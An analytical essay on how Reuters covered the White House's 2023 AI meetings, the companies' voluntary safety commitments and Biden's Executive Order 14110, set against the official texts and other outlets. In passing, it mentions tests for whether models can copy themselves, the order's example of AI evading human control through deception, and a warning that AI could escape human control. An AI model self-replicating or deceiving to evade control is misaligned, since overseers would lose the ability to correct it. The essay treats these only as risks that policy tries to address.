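# Reuters' coverage of the White House's voluntary AI commitments and Biden's executive order

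## Reuters and the White House's first AI meetings, spring 2023

In 2023 US President Joe Biden's administration tried to steer the development of artificial intelligence without waiting for Congress to pass a law. It met the heads of four AI companies in May, obtained safety pledges from seven companies in July and from others in September, and in October issued Executive Order 14110, which gave the federal government lengthy instructions on AI. Reuters, an international news agency, covered each step in short articles by a few reporters in Washington. Dozens of newspapers, radio stations and websites in many countries carried these articles, so their audiences received the same account.

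### How an agency story travels

Reuters is a news agency, or wire service, which gathers news and sells it to other outlets to reprint or rewrite. It dates from 1851 and belongs to the Canadian company Thomson Reuters. It sells to media organisations and professionals, runs its own website, and reaches financial firms only through the products of the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). In 2025 it published about 3.6 million stories and took in $853 million, of which $398 million came from the LSEG contract, according to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Nearly half its revenue therefore comes from supplying traders, which may be one reason its headlines in May 2023 named Microsoft and Google, which are publicly traded, and left out OpenAI and Anthropic, the two private companies at the same meeting.

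Client outlets publish syndicated copies of Reuters stories under their own mastheads, sometimes shortened or with a new headline, and these copies can have odd features. ThePrint, an Indian news site, ran Bose and Shepardson's *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers* with a note that the page was generated automatically from the Reuters feed and that ThePrint took no responsibility for it. The finance site Investing.com added share symbols to the text and dated it 9 May, five days after the event. Dubai Eye's copy has a stray share code in the first sentence and the name of a rival agency, AFP, above it (perhaps a photo credit).

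Estimates of how common copying is depend on the method. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used a program to compare the wording of a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The researchers then sorted 150 matched pairs by kind, using labels drafted by an AI assistant. Agency copy was the largest group, at 52 pairs, while 40 came from outlets with a common owner and 27 were false matches. The true share of copying is probably higher than 18.9%, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out the copies of many articles. The program also missed rewritten copies, matching none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

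Šķestere (2025), in *Pulling a rabbit out of a hat*, compared 1,318 articles about a reform of local government on leading Latvian news sites with the output of LETA, Latvia's only national news agency. About 37% of the articles repeated LETA almost word for word, and 47% were similar enough for her to count them as based on agency copy. The 47% figure is less certain, because her own check showed that texts at that level of similarity describe the same event, and two reporters can do that independently. A monopoly agency covering domestic politics is also very different from Reuters covering the White House. Still, both studies give a good reason not to count ten newspapers with the same story as ten sources.

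An agency story also changes during the day. Reuters' *Handbook of Journalism* (2008) set out the sequence. Reuters first sends an alert, a single line in capitals. A "newsbreak" of two or three short paragraphs follows within ten minutes, and an update of about 200 words follows within half an hour of the newsbreak. Later versions can run to 600 words, and each replaces the one before. For a scheduled event, reporters write the context in advance and add the news when it happens. They put the newest and most important facts at the top because editors and clients cut from the bottom.

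Background in news reports tends to stay in use longer than the news itself. On 4 April 2023 Biden told his council of science advisers that it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous and that companies must make sure their products were safe (Fortune, 2023). A month later Reuters condensed those remarks into a background paragraph, a passage on earlier events that an agency can reuse nearly word for word. KSL's *White House ends rally with Google, Microsoft, ChatGPT creators to discuss safety* repeated the paragraph almost unchanged and credited Reuters. *Rewrite the News* (2026), a study of how a Slovenian agency borrows from foreign ones, found a similar pattern. Most of the reused sentences were in the middle of articles, and the openings were the most original part.

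### Pledges, orders and standards

Reuters' 2023 stories cover several kinds of measures that differ considerably in force. A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no law requires a company to make, and the penalty for breaking it is mostly embarrassment.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal government. It can tell agencies how to use powers and money that Congress has already given them, but it cannot make a new law or budget. It can bind a private company only where an existing statute allows that, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Biden's October order relied on one such statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information.

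The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance that are generally voluntary for companies. Hunton's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* notes that NIST had released an AI Risk Management Framework earlier in 2023. Reuters' May stories mentioned the framework alongside a February executive order that directed agencies to eliminate bias in their own use of AI, but did not name NIST.

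### The invitation

The Express Tribune in Pakistan carried Reuters' first story, *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023), on 3 May, before the meeting. The story relied on an unnamed White House official and on the invitation to the four chief executives, which Reuters had seen. In the invitation, Biden said he expected that "companies like yours must make sure their products are safe" before the public gets them. Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023) and Nextgov's *White House to Hold ‘Frank’ Discussion With Top AI CEOs Thursday* (2023) also drew on the invitation, which both outlets had obtained.

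Reuters did not explain what would count as safe under the demand, or who would check. It listed privacy violations, bias, scams and misinformation as worries, mentioned national security and education, and pointed to a White House blog post about risks to workers. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The only critic it named was Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, who had called AI "a danger to the public" in a television interview and wanted some government oversight.

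### One day, four versions

The meeting took place on Thursday 4 May. Reuters' story about it went through at least four versions, and four survive because clients published the story at different hours.

In Bangladesh, Prothom Alo's *White House to meet Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers* reproduces fifteen paragraphs of the morning preview. It relies mainly on a senior administration official who promised a frank discussion of risks and would not be named. Gulf News' *White House will meet with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs* also has a preview from a senior official on condition of anonymity, so the White House had probably briefed several outlets. Ghana's news agency ran only the first six paragraphs of Reuters' *White House to meet Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers* (2023), which left out everything sceptical in the story, including an unfavourable comparison with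 Europe and a passage on promises that technology companies had failed to keep.

Bose's three-sentence newsbreak came next, carried by the American radio station WKZO. It reported that Vice President Kamala Harris had told the chief executives they had a "legal responsibility" to ensure the safety of their AI products. A third version, on ThePrint, reported that Biden attended the meeting. An unnamed White House official told Bose and Shepardson that the president had been briefed on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and had experimented with it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters on his way in that the White House wanted to "get it right".

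The final version of the Reuters story, which The Star in Malaysia published as *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers* (2023), moves Biden's message to the companies to the top and quotes Altman saying on his way out that the companies are "surprisingly on the same page". It also states without attribution that Biden "has used ChatGPT and experimented with it", a detail that Reuters had credited to an unnamed official only hours earlier. Silicon UK's *Biden Meets With Google, Microsoft Bosses Over AI* has nearly the same clause. The detail is harmless and most likely true, but readers of the final version could not tell that it came from a single unnamed source. On the record, the White House press secretary told reporters that Biden had been briefed on ChatGPT and knew how it worked, according to the Press Herald.

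Reuters dropped other details between morning and evening, although reporters were supposed to keep the facts of earlier versions under the handbook. The morning story cited the campaign group Avaaz's finding that social media platforms had labelled or removed only about one in five fake news articles in English. The final version omitted this figure but kept the conclusion it supported, that technology companies had repeatedly vowed to fight misinformation and failed. This was the only passage in the May stories that directly addressed whether such companies' promises can be trusted, and it came at the end, the part clients cut first.

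The concrete measures announced that day were modest. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes. The White House budget office would issue guidance on the government's own use of AI, and leading developers would submit their systems to a public evaluation. All three items came from a White House fact sheet for reporters, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), which describes the guidance as a draft for public comment. It lists seven developers, including Microsoft, that had agreed to the evaluation, which was to take place at the hacker convention DEFCON. Reuters listed only six and omitted Microsoft, although its headline named the company. The developers' agreement to take part was a small voluntary pledge, made two months before the larger ones.

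Reuters also made one judgement that no version attributes to anyone. It wrote that US regulators had "fallen short" of European governments' tough approach to technology regulation and their strong rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) and misinformation. The next sentence quotes a senior official's answer, "We don't see this as a race." The comparison is fair for online content, but Europe had no general AI law in force either, since the European Union had yet to adopt its AI Act.

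### Against the White House's own account

After the meeting, the White House issued a readout, an official summary of who came and what they discussed. Reuters based much of the final version of its story on the readout, so the two are easy to compare.

| Point | White House readout | Reuters, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's part | "dropped by" a meeting held by Harris and officials | "met with CEOs" |
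| Message on safety | companies have a "fundamental responsibility" | companies "must ensure" it |
| Risks | safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs, democratic values | risks to individuals, society and national security |
| Openness about AI systems | towards policymakers, the public and others | towards policymakers |
| Outcome | agreement that more work is needed; chief executives commit to keep talking | no mention |
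| Officials named | ten | five |

Nothing in the right-hand column is false, but the shortened versions made the meeting look firmer than it was. They presented Biden as leading it and giving the companies an order, and they left out how little it produced. They also omitted some of the officials present, including Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science and technology office, which had written the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and dropped the public from the list of those with whom companies needed to be open. AP's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* reported that Biden told the executives their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", a remark missing from the Reuters copies examined.

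Press coverage narrowed Harris's remark in a similar way. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) spoke of an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety and security of products, and added that every company must comply with existing laws. She named no law that requires an AI developer to prove a system safe before release. Reuters used "legal", the strongest of the three adjectives, whereas Manila Bulletin's *W. House says tech giants have 'moral' duty on AI* (2023) used "moral". Her full sentence supports either reading, but the Reuters wording suggests a warning about liability rather than a moral appeal.

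Every full version of the 4 May story lists the same dangers: privacy violations, skewed employment decisions, scams and misinformation campaigns. Reuters also included fake political advertising, citing a Republican video made entirely with AI imagery. People could already see or easily picture these harms. Reuters mentioned national security without explaining it, though the fact sheet had named cybersecurity and biosecurity as particular concerns. In the stories examined, nobody raised the possibility that people might lose control of a very capable system.

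Reuters also drew on a narrow range of speakers, but they came mostly from government, which is slightly unusual because AI news generally relies on industry. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a 2018 study from a research centre at Oxford, covered eight months of reporting in six British outlets. It found that a third of the articles relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government ones. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found that 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times' AI reporting worked in commercial technology. In Reuters' story of 4 May, most of the statements came from the government, through Harris, the readout and unnamed officials, and Altman spoke for the companies. No version quotes an academic, a campaigner or a member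 of Congress, and the only outside group mentioned is Avaaz, whose figure appears in the morning story. The Press Herald report on the same meeting quoted an outside commentator on technology regulation, so such people were available that day.

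## The voluntary commitments, July to September 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises about AI at the White House. *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence* (Shivaram, 2023), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, says the companies had worked on the wording with officials for about ten weeks. Reuters, which had only had general worries to report in May, now had a text to summarise, but it got the pledge in its headline partly wrong.

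### Eight pledges and a scope clause

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out the eight pledges under the headings of safety, security and trust. The pledges refer to red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm, and to model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The pledges also refer to provenance data, which is a record of where a file came from, and to watermarks, which are signals embedded in the content itself.

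| Commitment | Only for models "in scope"? | Reuters, 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, with outside experts taking part | yes | "thoroughly test systems" |
| 2. Work towards sharing information on risks with companies and governments | no | "share information" |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | yes | "invest in cybersecurity" |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | yes | no mention |
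| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and visual content | yes | watermark "all forms of content" |
| 6. Publish reports on what models can and cannot do, and on safety tests | yes | no mention |
| 7. Prioritise research on bias, privacy and other risks to society | no | "ensuring that the technology is free of bias" |
| 8. Apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change | no | medical research and climate change |

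Five of the eight pledges apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. On the day of the announcement, these five pledges therefore covered no model that the public could use. OpenAI could have continued selling GPT-4 without further red-teaming and not broken its commitments.

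The document also gives no way of measuring overall power, and the word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the pledges now cover most of the leading models, because the field passed GPT-4 long ago. But if the frontier moves as better models come out, the pledges cover only models that overtake the leader, and a company that always comes second would never have to do anything under these five pledges.

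Some of the detailed commitments were quite demanding. Companies promised that their red-teaming would give significant attention to whether a model makes it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it can help with cyberattacks, control physical systems or copy itself. They also agreed to limit access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it, and to include the results of adversarial testing in their published reports.

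The companies intend the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The document sets no end date or penalty, and it does not assign anyone to check compliance.

### Reuters' story in three versions

Bartz and Hu wrote the first version, *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety*, before the companies met Biden. Watermarking is in the headline, the first sentence and three of the eleven paragraphs, although it is only one of eight pledges. That is an understandable choice for a news agency, since readers can picture a mark on a fake image more easily than an insider-threat programme. The story leaves out the public reports and the bounties for reporting flaws. It also makes the pledge on bias sound firmer than it is. The companies agreed to prioritise research on avoiding bias, not to ensure that AI is free of it.

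In their third paragraph, Bartz and Hu wrote that the announcement "is seen as a win" for the administration's attempt to "regulate the technology", but they did not say who saw it that way. The word "regulate" is also too strong, since the White House had only persuaded companies to make promises.

A middle version, which Arab News (2023) ran under the same headline, added praise from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and a White House plan for an international framework. The updated Reuters version in The Star dropped both and added several remarks by Biden, including his caution that "we have a lot more work to do together". It also added a line saying that the US lagged the EU in regulating AI, and praise from the blog of Microsoft, which had signed the pledges that morning.

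No version of the Reuters story quotes a critic, though other newsrooms quoted several the same day. O'Brien and Miller's Associated Press story, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), which the broadcaster PBS posted just after noon, quoted James Steyer of the non-profit Common Sense Media, who said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. AP's later version, published by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023), replaced Steyer with Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, who objected that companies would never volunteer for measures that hurt their business models. AP also reported that the pledges left out jobs, competition, copyright and the resources needed to build the models.

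### How text got into the story

All three Reuters versions state that the companies would watermark "all forms of content, from text, images, audios, to videos". The commitments document does not mention text. Its fifth pledge covers only audio and visual content. Companies can meet it with "robust provenance, watermarking, or both", so a company could keep it without watermarking anything.

The pledge also covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its watermarking method, and it exempts the default voices of AI assistants and content that people can easily tell from reality. Reuters wrote that it was unclear how the watermark would be evident when people shared content. The document partly answers this by stating that the mark should identify the service or model that made the content, and that companies will build tools to check whether something came from their systems.

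The White House's publicity probably explains part of the mistake. Its fact sheet for reporters, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), promises technical means of telling users "when content is AI generated, such as a watermarking system". It does not limit this to sound and pictures, and it omits the scope clause. Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, was just as loose and spoke of "labeling content that has been altered or AI-generated". Like Reuters, Axios (2023) took the commitment to include text. Its interview with the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, explained watermarking as a sign that "an image or text passage" came from AI.

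However, the fact sheet does not list text either, and better information was available that day. The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023), a story by the French agency AFP, quoted a White House official as saying "it applies to audio and visual content". AP wrote of images at noon and of "images or audio" later. DW's *AI* (2023), which the German broadcaster assembled from all three agencies, reports that the companies will mark text, then in the next paragraph quotes the official saying that the system applies to audio and visual content.

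So the loose wording is a fair excuse for the morning version but a weaker one for the update. Reuters published the update after Biden had spoken and credited five reporters and three editors on it, but left the sentence about text unchanged. None of the copies examined has a correction.

The error matters because the AI product people knew best in July 2023 was ChatGPT, which writes text. Reuters mentioned ChatGPT's "human-sounding prose" in the same story. Readers could reasonably conclude that chatbot essays and emails would soon carry a hidden mark, which no company had promised.

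Reuters also left out the scope clause, which was arguably the bigger omission, though less visible. Without it, readers would have assumed that the companies had agreed to test and label the systems already on their phones. AP's noon story lacks the clause too, but the later version reports, near the end, that the pledge "mostly only applies" to models more powerful than existing ones. AP also mentioned the tests for self-replication.

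### Eight more companies

On 12 September the White House announced that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI had joined. *Adobe, others join White House's voluntary commitments on AI* (Bartz, 2023) covered this in a few paragraphs. Its first sentence describes the eight firms as signing "voluntary commitments governing artificial intelligence, which requires steps such as watermarking AI-generated content". A later version in the Cyprus Mail changes "requires" to "require". Read charitably, this means that companies oblige themselves to act by signing, but a hurried reader would probably think there were now rules. The headlines were clearer. Bartz's includes the word "voluntary" and doesn't mention requirements, and the headline of a later version, *Adobe, others join voluntary US scheme to manage AI risk* (Bartz and Hunnicutt, 2023), also includes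 "voluntary".

Reuters' September story was less positive than its July one. Reuters had reported in July that the pledges were "seen as a win", but now reported that they were "seen as a stopgap" because Congress had discussed AI legislation and passed nothing significant. It again did not name anyone who held this view, but the view is consistent with the document, in which the companies describe the pledges as lasting until regulation arrives.

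Reuters issued a correction to this story to change one company's name from "Scale" to "Scale AI". The corrected text still calls Stability AI "Stability".

The eight companies that joined in September signed a different text from the July one, though Reuters treated their signatures as additions to the July pledges. In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the pledges about particular models apply to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model. This is an improvement because these pledges can now apply to a firm such as Cohere before it overtakes the whole industry. Other changes loosen the terms. Companies need to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they share information in ways consistent with their contracts. Reuters mentioned none of these changes in the September stories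 examined. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

### Who would hold the companies to it

Reuters did not raise enforcement in July, though most of its competitors did. NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) reported that there was no exact outline of how the White House could hold companies accountable. When NPR asked Zients about this, he said the administration would use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, then added, "we do need legislation." He did not specify the levers. He told Axios that Congress would have to provide the "regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable", which comes close to admitting that the White House lacked it.

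The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the pledges contain no enforcement terms, but that the Federal Trade Commission might use Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices, against a company that publicly breaks them. Such a case would be hard to win because the agency would have to show that the company had broken a promise as vague as "advancing privacy".

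Most outside experts gave the pledges a qualified welcome. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that must lead to binding regulation. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from the privacy group EPIC, thanked the administration but said that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". Two academics who spoke to NPR were more worried about who had taken part in the discussions. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, did not want people with a financial stake leading the conversation, and the political economist Victor Menaldo expected established firms to shape the rules to suit themselves.

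Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, one of the companies involved, defended the commitments. He told AP that letting red-teamers try to break a model and then sharing their methods with rival developers was "a pretty significant commitment". He also thought such fierce competitors would not otherwise have come together.

### What the companies did afterwards

The fullest check on the pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted from the White House text. Using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, the researchers looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had done what each indicator describes, and gave one point or none. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on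 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is moderate agreement at best, since two people guessing would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the vague wording of the pledges and the uneven detail in the companies' public documents.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%, having signed only five months before the cut-off. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for all the dangers on the White House's list, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

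Security for model weights scored worst, with an average of 17% in the study's summary and 23% in its results. The discrepancy appears to come from Palantir, which has full marks for this pledge in the detailed scores but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero. Changing that one entry turns one average into the other. Either score is poor, but it is also the least reliable in the study, because a company with good security has sound reasons not to describe it publicly.

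Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, but the companies promised to disclose information only in the sixth pledge. A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. A high score does not show that the pledge changed the company's behavior, since OpenAI or Google might have red-teamed their models anyway. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, which avoids having to decide which models the scope clause covers.

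Earlier checks by journalists had similar results. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. Wang and colleagues summarise her findings as progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but much less on sharing information and reporting. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also from summer 2024, relied mainly on the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who found that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although Meta said it tested for related cyber abilities.

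Stein-Perlman also faulted OpenAI because its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, excluded problems with the models themselves. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for the same pledge. OpenAI may have changed its scheme, or the two assessments may rest on different readings of a loosely worded sentence. Either way, the pledge is hard to enforce because it allows both verdicts.

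The pledges outlasted the Biden administration, at least on paper. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog, noticed that Anthropic had deleted them from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported the deletion and a reply from Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, that it still intended to honour them. Anthropic now has a public page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, but a company can revise such a page whenever it likes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this a central complaint in its assessment of AI laboratories' voluntary commitments, including those of July 2023. It rates them as failing on four of six dimensions and strained on the other two, and argues that competition weakens such promises because a company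 that spends less on safety can undercut its rivals.

### Watermarking since the pledge

Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, the subject of Reuters' headline, in Wang and colleagues' scores. That average is inflated because eight of the fourteen companies with full marks made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Reuters reported that the pledge covered text; if it had, those eight could not have passed by default. The eight companies that did make audio or image models averaged 84%, still the best result for any pledge. Many of them follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose labels record how a file was made. Meta adds visible and invisible watermarks across its services, according to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025).

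Results are much worse outside this small group. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% and adequate labelling of deepfakes in 8%. The two studies are compatible because one scored a few large companies on their own documents, while the other examined widely used tools, many presumably from firms that never signed the commitments. It is unclear how far those figures have risen by late 2026. Marking AI-generated content is shifting from a voluntary commitment to a legal duty in many places, including under the European Union's AI Act.

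## The executive order of 30 October 2023

Executive Order 14110 went further than the pledges because one part of it could compel companies to act. Most of its 36 pages in the Federal Register direct government departments to study, write or plan things. Section 4.2 directs the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to make AI developers hand over information. Reuters sensibly led its story with that duty, but gave it a deadline that the section does not contain.

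### A story that grew through the day

Reuters published the first version of its story at about 5 a.m. Washington time, hours before Biden signed the order, and was still updating it at 7:46 p.m. China Daily's Hong Kong site ran an early version, Reuters' *White House unveils wide-ranging action against AI risks* (2023). Later copies appeared in the American insurance magazine Carrier Management (2023), on ThePrint as Mason and Alper's *Biden administration aims to cut AI risks with executive order*, and on the South African site BusinessLIVE (2023). Investing.com has the last version, by Mason, Hunnicutt and Alper (2023).

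| Copy | New voices | Gone since the copy before |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters in China Daily | Bruce Reed of the White House, an unnamed official, British prime minister Rishi Sunak | |
| Carrier Management | IBM, the trade association NetChoice | nothing of note |
| Mason and Alper | investor Bradley Tusk, Senator Mark Warner | IBM, Reed, Sunak, the official's remark that the order had the force of law |
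| BusinessLIVE | Biden, campaigner Max Tegmark, Senator Chuck Schumer | Warner |
| Mason and colleagues | none, but a new passage on copyright | nothing of note |

Reuters improved the story as it updated it through the day. The dawn version quoted only governments, but by evening the story included three outsiders who criticised or doubted the order. The July story had included none. However, Reuters also removed Sunak's warning that AI could, at worst, "escape human control". The May stories had not mentioned that possibility, and the order includes it in a definition.

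Reuters kept other sentences after they were out of date. In its 7:46 p.m. version, it still reported that the Group of Seven countries "will agree" a code of conduct for AI companies on Monday, although Biden had told his audience that afternoon that the code was out, and AP had reported it as agreed by 5:29 p.m.

### What section 4.2 demands

All five copies state that developers of AI systems that pose risks to national security, the economy, public health or safety must share safety-test results with the government "before they are released to the public". The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from companies, but imposes nothing on them directly.

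The duty falls on companies that are developing, or show an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that is useful in many settings and performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A model that could easily be modified to perform well at such tasks also qualifies. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards that stop ordinary users from reaching these abilities do not exempt a model.

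These companies must report "on an ongoing basis" on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, including how they protect it from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how they secure them
- how the model performs in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and what they have done to make it safer.

NIST had 270 days to write that guidance. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

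Section 4.2 does not mention release. It does not require companies to run tests, since the interim rule covers only testing "that the company has conducted", and it gives no official the power to delay or forbid a launch. Reuters' wording suggests that a product must pass a check before it reaches the market, which would be much stronger regulation.

In another respect, Reuters made the order sound weaker than it was. Its story mentioned only test results and left out the required reports on training and on the security of model weights. Readers would not have learned that the duty to report began when a company planned to train a model, perhaps a year or more before anyone could buy it, or that it covered models a company kept for its own use.

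How much the error matters depends on the reader. Developers usually test a model before launching it, so continuous reporting would probably have given the government many results before release. But a company lawyer or an investor would want to know whether the government could delay a product, and under section 4.2 it could not.

### Where "before release" came from

The phrase almost certainly comes from the White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It states that companies must notify the government when training a model and must share all red-team results. The next sentence says these measures will make AI systems "safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public". Reuters turned this description of what the administration hoped to achieve into a deadline for handing over results.

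Early in the day Reuters had little information beyond the fact sheet, because the White House released it before the text of the order, as Andrews reported in *White House rolls out comprehensive executive order on AI* for a privacy professionals' association. Biden went further than the fact sheet. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he told guests that the order would make companies prove their most powerful systems "are safe before allowing them to be used", and spoke of "rigorous independent test results". A reporter who checked the dawn story against the speech would have found it confirmed, although Section 4.2 of the order requires neither proof of safety nor independent testing.

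NPR made the same simplification. Its story, which ran as Michigan Public's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI*, describes companies notifying the government and sharing results "before releasing systems". AP did not. *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) says leading developers must share test results and other information, without specifying when. It uses "before public release" only in the next sentence, to describe the purpose of NIST's standards, as the fact sheet does. AP's early version, *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), was also correct on this point, so a reporter could have avoided the mistake with the material available that morning.

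Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* also gave no deadline for sharing results, but it contained two other errors. It said NIST would set tests that companies "must undertake" before release, when the order calls only for guidelines from NIST. It also said the order "codifies" the July pledges. Section 4.2 of the order overlaps with the pledges on red-teaming and the security of model weights, but it does not make any of the eight pledges law.

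Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports on a later order, in which President Donald Trump asked companies in June 2026 to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary.

### Which models the duty covered

Reuters wrote of "AI systems that pose risks", which could describe almost any chatbot. The fact sheet had at least specified "serious" risk. The order left the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions, and set thresholds in the meantime based on computing power, counted in arithmetic operations:

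| Covered until Commerce decided otherwise | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model, by total operations used in training | more than 10^26 |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 |
| A computing cluster in one data centre with fast internal links | 10^20 operations a second, in theory |

The cluster threshold covered sites that could train a reportable general model within a month or two. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations a second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of theoretical speed, and at a third of it the same job would take about five weeks. A site a tenth as powerful could still train such a model, in almost four months at full speed or nearly a year at a third of it, and its owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

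The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, and the same cluster would reach it in under 17 minutes. The drafters presumably thought that a fairly small model trained on genetic sequences could be dangerous.

No model on the market in October 2023 appears to have crossed the general threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, roughly a fifth of the threshold. Epoch rates that estimate as low-precision, but the true figure would have to be nearly five times as large for GPT-4 to have crossed it. An October 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* still listed no model believed to exceed 10^26 operations.

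Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3 as the first model above the order's compute threshold. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. As far as Epoch can tell from public information, no general model above the threshold was released to the public while the order was in force. The reporting duty still had some effect in that period, because xAI and anyone else planning a training run of that size had to report to the government before and during training. The threshold would also have covered many more models later. Epoch projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment.

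None of the Reuters copies mentions a threshold, and AP, NPR, Roll Call and the fact sheet also left it out. Most of the public therefore heard about a rule for risky AI without learning that it exempted every well-known chatbot then available. The July pledges had a scope clause with much the same effect, which Reuters had also omitted.

### Standards, watermarks, copyright, discrimination and jobs

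The rest of the Reuters story covers measures aimed mainly at government agencies. Agencies would set standards for safety testing and address chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. Landlords, federal benefits programmes and federal contractors would receive guidance on keeping algorithms from worsening discrimination. The government would draw up best practices on harms to workers, including job losses, and report on AI's effects on the labour market. Reuters took most of this nearly word for word from the fact sheet, and its verbs ("calls for", "develop") don't overstate the measures.

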